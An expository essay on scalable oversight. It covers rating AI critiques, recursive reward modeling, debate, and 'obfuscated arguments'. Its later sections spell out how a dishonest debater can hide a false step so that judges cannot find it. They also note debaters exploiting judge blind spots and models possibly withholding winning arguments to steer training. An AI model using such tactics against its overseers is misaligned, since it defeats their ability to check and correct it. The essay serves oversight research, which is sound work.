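# Rating critiques as a recursive oversight problem

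## Why a critique has to be judged in its turn

Companies train large language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare or score a model's answers, and training then makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This depends on people being able to tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Even a conscientious reader can miss a bug in a long program or a gap in a proof, and training then rewards the flawed answer. Researchers call the search for ways round this problem scalable oversight. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) makes the strong claim that typical people can already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help.

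One proposed way to help a person evaluate an answer is to have a model criticise it, which gives the person a list of alleged faults to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write such critiques and stated the assumption behind the plan, that judging the help must be easier than judging the original answer. Their example is that confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one.

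A model's critique has to be judged because it is itself a model's output and can be wrong. Here, the *output* is whatever someone wants judged first, such as an answer, summary, program or proof. A *critique* is a statement that the output has a particular flaw, and it is *valid* if the flaw exists and matters to the output's quality. The *rater* is the person or model that decides whether a critique is valid. Saunders and colleagues treated that decision as a separate task, which they called helpfulness, and trained their models on it alongside writing critiques.

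### Four critiques of one program

Suppose a school wants a function that averages exam marks. The requirement has five sentences:

> The function receives a list of whole numbers, one for each pupil. It ignores −1, which stands for an absent pupil, and any number above 100, which is a typing error. It returns the mean of the remaining marks, rounded to one decimal place, or None if no marks remain.

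A model writes this in the programming language Python:

```python
def average(marks):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for m in marks:
        if m > 0:
            total = total + m
            count = count + 1
    return round(total / count)
```

The program goes through the marks, adds up those greater than zero, counts them, and divides. A critic submits four critiques:

- "For the marks 0 and 10 the program returns 10. The mean is 5."
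- "The requirement has 'rounded to one decimal place', but the last line rounds to a whole number."
- "The program does nothing about typing errors."
- "One function should not both filter the marks and average them."

To check the complaint about 0 and 10, the rater only has to run the program once and do a little mental arithmetic. She doesn't need to understand the code or see that the comparison `m > 0` discards every genuine zero. Without the critique, she would have had to think of trying zero herself, which is the hard part. Evidence that a rater can check without judging the whole output is called a *witness*.

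To check the complaint about rounding, she finds the quoted words in the requirement and then reads the last line of the program. She needs to know only that Python's `round` gives a whole number unless the programmer asks for decimals. This also takes far less work than judging the program unaided.

The complaint about typing errors is about missing code, so the critic has no line to point to. To accept the complaint, the rater has to read the whole requirement to see whether it covers typing errors, and then the whole program to make sure that nothing handles them. That is most of the work of judging the program without a critique, except that she doesn't have to think of typing errors herself. This hardly matters with eight lines, but in a program of many files, the check could be in a file that neither she nor the critic has opened. The critic could have spared her this reading by giving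 an example: for the marks 150 and 50, the program returns 100, but under the requirement it should return 50. She could then confirm the omission as quickly as the lost zero. The effort needed to judge a critique therefore depends on how the critic presents the complaint as well as on the flaw.

The rater can't settle the complaint about design by running the program or looking something up. A programmer who expects the school to change its rules every year may want the filter in its own function, while another may find that fussy for eight lines. To judge the complaint, the rater needs experience maintaining such programs and a standard for deciding which design is better. If she has neither, she can judge this critique no better than she could have judged the design by herself.

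### A false critique that looks like a true one

All four complaints concern a program with real faults. Suppose now that the programmer repairs it:

```python
def average(marks):
    kept = [m for m in marks if 0 <= m <= 100]
    if not kept:
        return None
    return round(sum(kept) / len(kept), 1)
```

This version meets the requirement. A critic writes, "The program crashes if a mark arrives as text, such as '85'." The rater tries it, and the program does crash. The critique is still invalid, because the function receives whole numbers and the case cannot arise. By contrast, this critique of the faulty version is valid: "The program crashes if every pupil was absent." The faulty version divides by zero in that case, when it should return None. Both critiques name an input that does crash the program, so a rater who checks only for the crash will accept both. The rater can tell them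 apart only by checking them against the first sentence of the requirement.

AI reviewers make this kind of mistake often. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) took more than 700 programming tasks, paired each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five language models whether the code met the requirement, without giving them tests to run. The models frequently rejected correct programs. The dangers that Jin and Chen describe include invented constraints, speculation about crashes, and style rules with no bearing on the requirement. The models misjudged more often when they were asked for an explanation and a corrected program as well as a yes or no. A person needs an explanation to check a rejection, but here asking for checkable reasons also produced more false ones. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. Saunders and colleagues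 had already acknowledged, as a limit of their own work, that a misleading critique of a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

Someone can object to a critique by saying, "The requirement guarantees whole numbers, so text never reaches this function." This objection is a *second-order critique*, a critique of a critique. The critic might reply that the school's old spreadsheet stores marks as text regardless of the requirement, which would be a third-order critique. If nobody can tell who is right without another opinion, the result is a *regress*, in which every judgement of a critique needs a further judgement to support it. Here somebody can end the chain by opening the spreadsheet. A *stopping point* is anything that lets a chain of critiques end without a further critique. A test run, an answer key or an expert's label can serve as one.

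Known answers can end the recursion of judging critiques, but only partly, as a training method from June 2026 shows. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the strong model uses each critique to revise its answer. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so nobody has to argue about the critique as long as somebody knows the correct answer. But a strong model can also repair its answer after reading a vague or irrelevant critique, so the method also checks whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance for revision. This second check is again a judgement of a critique, and it can't be verified against the answer key.

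### The case that judging a critique is easier

Much of the optimism about critiques rests on the observation that checking work is often easier than doing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, applied the point to less tidy work, including academic research. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, so evaluation can provide a good deal of information in about a hundredth of the time it takes to write the paper.

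A critique is also a piece of work, so if checking is easier than producing, criticising a critique should be easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, and suggest that perhaps the same holds at every level above. They give the example of a complex proof, which is hard to review directly, whereas someone who reviews a critique of it starts with the key steps already marked. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments without going through every detail.

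The comparison is made because a critique narrows attention to one place. Declaring a program free of faults is a claim about every line and every possible input, while alleging a fault is a claim about one of them, which a single confirmed instance is enough to establish. For the averaging function, the marks 0 and 10 are such an instance. The manager is a weaker analogy, because managers also eventually see how a project turned out, and a rater whose only source is the critique has no such correction. In the scheme of Wen and colleagues, each higher critic receives the question, the answers and all the critiques below, so the amount to read grows with every level even where attention narrows.

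### The case that it need not be

Narrowing helps only with flaws that are in one place, which omissions are not, as the complaint about typing errors showed. The problem is harder when the critics themselves omit something. A rater may check ten critiques, find them all valid, and still not know about an eleventh flaw that is worse than the rest. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project on describing videos, separates these requirements by asking that critiques be accurate (they invent nothing), complete (they cover every error) and constructive (they explain how to fix the errors). A rater can check accuracy one critique at a time, but to check completeness she has to know all the flaws in the output, in which case she hardly needs the critiques.

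Severity poses a similar problem, because a valid critique must allege a flaw that matters. Saunders and colleagues had raters grade flaws as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. Whether a missing detail is minor or critical depends on the summary's purpose and what else it contains, so the rater must again consider the whole summary.

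People can also agree on the facts and still dispute the standard. The repaired program returns 2.2 for the marks 2, 2, 2 and 3. The exact mean is 2.25, and Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, where most schools would expect 2.3. Anyone can reproduce this result, but whether a critique that reports it is valid depends on who has the authority to make a rule for halves, since the requirement doesn't contain one. Such disputes are common in less exact work. The raters in the study by Saunders and colleagues agreed on critiques about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the summaries themselves.

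Some critiques raise a question as hard as the one they were meant to settle. Saunders and colleagues give the example of climate change, where asking how to solve the problem may lead to complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. Suppose the output is a plan for a carbon tax and the critique is that the tax would cost more than the damage it prevents. The critique identifies what the rater needs to check but doesn't make her better able to check it, because she would have to estimate the cost, which takes expertise in economics, and the damage, which again depends on predictions about the climate.

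A rater's own knowledge also limits how well it can judge a critique. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge answers to questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The models found it harder to judge answers to the questions that they found hard to answer themselves. Those models are now several generations old, but any rater that lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw in an answer may, for the same reason, miss a mistake in a critique of that answer.

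Leike made exceptions to his principle. An output designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. He also left open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator cannot run the code, for instance because it might break out of its test environment. In that case, he wrote, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Critiques would also be harder to judge under this restriction, since the easiest one to check in the averaging example was easy only because the rater could run the code.

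Scientists face the same problem when they judge peer reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 24,000 evaluations of the reviews that papers received at NeurIPS 2022. Although the evaluators were experts in the field, two who evaluated the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. In a randomised trial, the researchers also used repetition and filler to lengthen ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, and showed each of 458 evaluators either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The evaluators scored whole reviews and did not decide whether a particular alleged flaw existed, so the results apply much more to critiques like the complaint about design than to critiques that come with a failing input.

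### What another level does to the error

How much damage an imperfect rater does, and whether a further level repairs it, is partly a matter of arithmetic. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. A critic submits ten critiques, of which four are valid. The rater accepts 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. On average she accepts 3.6 valid and 1.8 invalid critiques, 5.4 in all, so a third of what she accepts is wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of valid critiques among those submitted, *h* the rate at which the rater accepts valid ones and *f* the rate at which she accepts invalid ones, then

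share of accepted critiques that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The formula shows that the share of accepted critiques that are invalid depends on how many critiques were valid to begin with, as well as on the rater's skill. If the output improves so that only one critique in ten is valid, the same rater accepts 0.9 valid and 2.7 invalid critiques out of every ten, so three quarters of those she accepts are invalid. If the program is correct, like the repaired one above, every critique she accepts is invalid. Developers who train the critic on her verdicts reward it for these invalid critiques too.

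A second-order critique of each verdict can be used in two ways. Its judgement can replace the rater's for all ten critiques, or it can be used only to reject critiques that she has accepted.

| Who decides | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Share of accepted that is wrong | Valid lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater alone (accepts 90% of valid, 30% of invalid) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 33% | 0.4 |
| A better judge replaces her verdict (95%, 10%) | 3.8 | 0.6 | 14% | 0.2 |
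| A worse judge replaces her verdict (80%, 50%) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 48% | 0.8 |
| The worse judge only strikes out, with independent mistakes | 2.9 | 0.9 | 24% | 1.1 |
| A judge with her blind spots only strikes out (keeps 80% of the valid, 90% of the invalid) | 2.9 | 1.6 | 36% | 1.1 |

When the second verdict replaces the first, the final error is the second judge's error, whatever the rater did. A better judge lowers the share of wrong critiques from 33% to 14%. A worse one raises it to 48%, in which case the extra level uses more resources and adds error.

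Striking out is more forgiving of a poor judge. Even the worse judge lowers the share of invalid critiques to 24% if it errs independently of the rater, but it also removes more than a quarter of the valid ones. Independence is a strong assumption, because the 1.8 invalid critiques that reach the second judge have already fooled the rater, and a judge who shares the rater's training, or is a copy of the same model, will probably fall for many of them too. In the last row, the judge keeps invalid critiques more readily than valid ones, and the invalid share rises to 36%. The share alone is also a poor guide, because a judge who rejected almost everything could make it very small while discarding nearly all the valid critiques.

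When a higher level's verdict replaces the one below, adding that level helps only if its judgement is more reliable. A level that can only reject the lower level's output doesn't have to be more reliable, but it must make different mistakes. Checking either condition requires *ground truth*, a correct verdict known independently of both critic and rater, and people mostly want help from critiques on tasks where they have no ground truth.

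## Recursive reward modeling and debate as chains of critiques

Each added level of judgement needs a reliable judge. Two proposals from 2018 try to solve this problem through training. In *recursive reward modeling*, people judge each new AI system with help from an assistant trained earlier on an easier task. In *debate*, two models argue against each other and a person names the winner. Both schemes allow other kinds of help besides critiques, but using critiques creates a regress because each critique also has to be judged. The two schemes end this regress in different ways.

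### Assistants trained from the bottom up

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person judges some of an AI agent's results, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from her feedback to predict how she would judge others. The agent learns by trial and error to do whatever the reward model scores highly. The person keeps giving feedback throughout training, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that no longer changes. She never has to demonstrate the task, but she does have to recognise a good result.

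Sometimes she can't, because the result is too technical or takes years to show its effects. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose repeating the procedure:

1. Train a first agent on tasks whose results people can judge unaided.
2. Let this agent help people judge a second agent's results on a harder task, and train the second agent on those assisted judgements.
3. Let the second agent help people judge a third, and so on.

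"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every score would take a person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so they can tell whether an assistant has done it well.

The plan assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For the levels to build on each other, each assistant's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception, since someone who can't answer such a question can't judge a bare "yes" either. They expect the assumption to hold if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

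A regress can arise when the assistant helps by writing critiques. Suppose its job is to find bugs in programs. To train it, the user has to reward valid critiques but not invalid ones, so she must judge critiques before she has a trained critic to help her. If she can do this alone, the chain is short, because she can train the critic and then use it to help her judge programs. But she may not be able to. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) considered a bug that a critic can prove only with a complicated test case. The test case is itself a program and may be wrong, so the user needs another assistant to look for bugs in it.

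This does no harm as long as each further assistant has an easier task than the one before, because the chain then reaches a task that people can judge without help. Leike added that the dependencies must not be circular. If the assistant that checks the tests were trained on verdicts based on those same tests, its approval would add no evidence that the tests are sound.

The user also has to know how far a task is beyond what she can judge, which Leike called a core open problem. A model may be better than its supervisors at telling which tasks they can check. He worried that it would detect when a task was too hard for the current level of supervision and then act without constraint.

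Another difficulty is that the user must divide the evaluation into parts and combine the results. Leike and colleagues warn that the division must be exhaustive, since the agent can do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no assistant checks the novel for plagiarism, copying a good novel earns a high score. They suggest having one agent propose the list of aspects and a simpler agent criticise it for omissions. As with any set of critiques, the user can confirm that a reported omission is real but can't confirm that the list is now complete.

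Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a proof by induction, in which every agent is aligned if the first is aligned with the user's intentions and each aligned agent helps produce an aligned successor. But training achieves this only approximately. They leave open whether small mistakes at one level cause larger ones at the next, or whether safeguards such as groups of agents that look for each other's mistakes could keep the errors small.

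### An opponent who chooses what to dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose playing out the regress of critiques as a game. Two agents, which can be copies of one model, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The reward is *zero-sum*: one agent gains exactly what the other loses, so each benefits from exposing a flaw in what the other has said. After training, users can take an agent's answer without holding a debate.

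"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after Bob's first statement, and again after Alice's objection, but both times she would have lacked relevant information. The debate therefore continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was already enough to refute Alaska.

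The judge therefore has to settle only the last disputed point. Irving and colleagues use the task of counting primes to show how far this can go. In a small version of the task, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to split her total, so she says that there are four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She splits that into one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge's only other task was to check that Alice's figures added up. For a billion numbers, about 30 such splits would be enough.

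All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in a given setting, and they ran a small one with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six bright pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images.

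The two figures are not quite comparable, because the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the judge in the debate between only two, although the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies. When the judge in the debate could choose any of the ten digits, it was right 74.4% of the time. That is still a clear gain, but neither player could lie about a pixel, so the judge could accept each one without further argument, which isn't possible with the evidence in most disputes.

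### Weighing many reports or settling one dispute

Suppose a company wants to judge a long program. Under recursive reward modeling, its reviewer might receive test results, a summary of the design and a dozen critiques, and would combine them into one judgement. In a debate, Bob would pick the single fault he can best defend, and the outcome would depend entirely on whether his criticism withstands Alice's replies.

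One advantage of debate is that nobody needs to list in advance what to check, since an opponent has a reason to look for whatever others overlooked. Irving and colleagues make this point when they compare debate with amplification, in which a person divides a question into easier ones and a model answers them. Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification. Plain amplification depends on a person to think of the right subquestions, while debaters can find them even where no person could. A debate can also be shorter. If the judge can compare any two vacation destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because the second debater wins by naming a better place if the first debater's choice isn't the best.

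The disadvantage is that some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence taken together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and state how confident it is in each part, so that the other can attack any part stated too confidently. They are sure this works when the considerations simply add up, as the primes do, but they are not sure it works in general.

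A single dispute can also give a small flaw too much weight. Saunders and colleagues describe a two-step debate in which a model writes one critique and a person accepts the answer only if the critique is not valid and helpful. This rule can reject a good answer over a justified but petty complaint. When they tested it on summaries, it did worse than judging the summaries directly. They add that recursive reward modeling may be easier to start with, because a person who sees several critiques can ignore the bad ones, whereas debate needs a reliable judge of critiques from the start.

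### From P to PSPACE

The theoretical case for both schemes comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It replaces the models with players that have unlimited computing power. The question is then which problems the judge can settle with the players' help.

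Without help, the judge can settle problems in the class P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If a player can propose a solution, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed one is easy. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find.

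The *polynomial hierarchy* continues this series. At each level another player gets a move, as *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) explains with a game between an Alice and a Bob. Saunders and colleagues match the levels to ways of training a model:

| Level | What the person judges | The question that the game settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (P) | Nothing; she does the task and the model imitates her | What would she answer herself? |
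| 1 (NP) | Answers | Is there an answer that she accepts? |
| 2 | Critiques of answers | Is there an answer to which nobody can raise a critique that she accepts? |
| 3 | Critiques of critiques | Is there an answer for which every critique meets an objection that she accepts? |

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of moves in a debate may grow with the size of the problem, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom a perfectly played debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns.

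Two small formulas show what a critique is in this setting. Every letter stands for either true or false. The first formula belongs to level 2:

> There is some *x* such that, for every *y*: (*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*).

Alice answers by choosing *x*, and Bob criticises her answer by choosing *y*. If Alice chooses false, Bob chooses *y* = false, and the judge puts both values into the formula. The first bracket becomes "false or false", which is false, so the whole formula is false and Bob's critique is valid. If Alice chooses true, both brackets are true whatever Bob chooses, so no valid critique exists. Without Bob, the judge would have to try every value of *y*. There are only two here, but if Bob had a hundred variables to set, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations.

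The second formula adds a move and belongs to level 3:

> There is some *x* such that, for every *y*, there is some *z*: *x* and (*y* differs from *z*).

Alice chooses *x* = true, and Bob criticises this with *y* = true. The judge can't tell whether his critique is valid, because the formula fails if *z* is true and holds if *z* is false. Alice replies with *z* = false. The judge substitutes all three values, finds that the formula holds, and rejects the critique. If Bob had chosen *y* = false, Alice would have replied with *z* = true, so she can defeat every critique of *x* = true. She could not have defended *x* = false, because the formula then fails for every *y* and *z*.

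The chain ends here because all three letters in the formula have values, so no moves are left and the judge can evaluate the formula with a quick substitution. The order of the moves also matters, because if Alice had to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*, Bob could copy her value and win every time.

No formula determines how many replies an ordinary dispute needs or who gets the last one. Irving and colleagues therefore require that further argument stop persuading the judge after a reasonable number of statements. They suggest testing this by asking for the judge's opinion as the debate goes on. If each new statement still changes her mind at the end, the method isn't working.

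### Players who have to learn the game

The PSPACE result applies to players who already play perfectly, which can be very demanding. In the primes example, the judge has little to do, but an honest Alice must know the correct count for every range that Bob might dispute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) acknowledge that the original framework assumed an honest player able to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest player who may use exponentially many. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that these protocols cover a more limited class of problems. With limited players, there is also a new danger that a false argument will contain a faulty step neither of them can find.

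Models would also have to learn good play from the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues had described how this could go wrong. Both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that training may not find an honest player's winning strategy even if one exists. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and must infer it from her verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. The paper constructs problems that two opposed debaters can never learn, but that two cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These problems show that the zero-sum reward, which was supposed to bring out the truth, can hinder learning it, but they are special cases and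 don't show that debate training usually fails.

Lechner and colleagues also question the analogy. They think an AI system's advantage over people will probably come more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computation. If so, the formulas are a poor guide to many real critiques, because a judge can check a formula by substituting values but can't check an unfamiliar fact that way.

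Supporters of debate accept much of this. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep a research agent honest. Irving, the first author of the original proposal, is a co-author. The developer would need evidence that training had brought the models close to their best play, and that the models were not deliberately avoiding winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing those arguments. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get robust evidence that models aren't doing this. They conclude that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from debate, though they expect better techniques to help.

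### A judge who makes mistakes

In the formulas, the judge never makes a mistake in the final substitution, but human judges do make mistakes, and debaters have a reason to look for them. In the experiment with digits, the liars found the judge's weak spots on a small scale. With random pixels, the classifier's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules also helped the liars, because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one.

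Lechner and colleagues calculate how much wrong verdicts can harm training. They construct problems in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but *k* wrong verdicts can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. When a learner instead sees the correct answers directly and some of them are corrupted, its error rate can fall to the rate of corruption. The difference could matter in practice, because wrong verdicts on critiques are common. If every critique has one correct verdict, at least one rater is wrong whenever two disagree, so the 75% agreement in the study by Saunders and colleagues means that on average at least one verdict in eight was wrong.

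*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is favourable to debate as a way of training a stronger model with a weaker model as judge. It nevertheless argues that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words per critic prevented this in the paper's tests, but a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The paper also reports that learning to persuade the judge of the true solution seems much harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

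### Disputes that do not come apart

Both the prime count and the formulas divide into pieces that a judge can check one at a time. Irving and colleagues imagine doing the same with a proof of several thousand pages in a field the judge doesn't know. Alice says the first mistake is in a certain lemma, Bob defends the lemma, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. Alice can't keep moving to new objections, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. The judge may be able to check that the inference's conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

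Outside mathematics, the pieces may not be easier to judge than the whole. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, judging a critique sometimes meant deriving the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming an error in one place. The paper also warns that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgements or unclear standards of correctness. Buhl and colleagues restrict their proposal to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate only in fields with verifiable answers, where researchers can measure whether it makes a weaker judge more accurate.

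Newer protocols make the requirement of divisibility explicit. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. An honest prover can always win if it finds one *stable* way to divide the claim into solvable parts, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues, who base their sketch on this protocol, explain that it gives no answer to a question without such a division. This avoids a false answer, but they concede that the protocol would not be very useful if it left a large share of people's questions unanswered.

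## Obfuscated arguments: when the faulty step cannot be found

Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Researchers at OpenAI tested this with people in place of the models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that they wanted rules that would let a non-expert get correct and helpful answers from experts. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and that they had no remedy for this problem.

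### Debates about physics

The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The first judges, whom the researchers recruited online, often seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the judges couldn't solve the debated problems themselves.

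Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| What the dishonest debater did | How the researchers changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state separate claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Either side may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
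| Kept returning to the same question | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate continues |
| Overstated how likely a claim was | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |
| Used a word in two senses | Either side may cross-examine the other |

*Cross-examination* lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent made a statement. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5; if he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She has counted 5 twice, but the judge won't see this if the debate follows only one of the counts. Under cross-examination, Bob can ask the saved copy whether each range includes 5. The copy was saved before Bob chose which count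 to dispute, so it can't adapt its answer to his choice. Alice must either settle in advance on what each range includes or risk contradicting herself in front of the judge.

The researchers couldn't copy a human debater, so a teammate answered instead, having read the debate only up to the disputed statement. In theory, cross-examination also makes debate more powerful. Barnes and Christiano extended the earlier result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long but can be checked piece by piece. That result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination also doesn't help against a debater who uses every word consistently and doesn't know where her own argument goes wrong.

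### One false step among a hundred

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. In their example, Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which. If he always could, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and doing that is believed to be far beyond any existing computer.

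An *obfuscated argument* is a long false argument whose faulty step neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Suppose Alice's conclusion rests on 100 steps, all of which must be true, and exactly one is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows by other means that the conclusion is wrong, so he knows some step fails, but each step looks 99% likely to be true to him. If he picks one at random for the judge to inspect, she finds the error 1% of the time. Otherwise she finds that Bob has disputed a correct step, and Alice wins. To have a 50% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to inspect 50 steps.

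Bob's only truthful critique is "There is an error somewhere." It is valid, because the error exists and ruins the argument, but he can't help the judge confirm it. A dishonest Bob can say exactly the same about a sound argument. Suppose the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely. If she checks one random step and it is correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.25%. After 10 correct steps it is 53%, and after 50 it is 67%. The debate ends with a question that the judge can answer, but answering it gives her almost no evidence about Alice's conclusion.

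Alice doesn't need a special problem like factoring to do this. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can decide, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second fails, because F is false. If A is false, the first fails. When Bob disputes the first claim, Alice picks another undecided statement, B, and defends A with two further claims:

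- If B is true, then A is true.
- If the previous claim is true, then A is true.

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Alice can split the other original claim in the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims, but only one is ever false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

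Alice looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer. She then defends both points in the same way, without having to know where the error ends up.

### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

Bob can counter the factoring argument by explaining to the judge that an error in the proof of his primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody finds an error in his proof, that is good evidence that it is sound, whereas nobody would expect to find the error in Alice's. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate.

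They found no such weakness in the false arguments about physics, which concerned an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to look at every claim. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had 20 to 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have made the whole argument fail. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much. Even if a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps and her possible mistakes are independent, she should be only 37% sure that all 100 are correct.

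An honest expert might try to explain to the judge why Alice's argument is suspicious. When a reader suggested this, the researchers agreed that it was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. An expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and sense that a certain approach gets messy. That can be a good reason to distrust an argument, but it is hard to prove to a layperson step by step. Experts can be justifiably confident about many more questions than they can settle with an argument a layperson could check.

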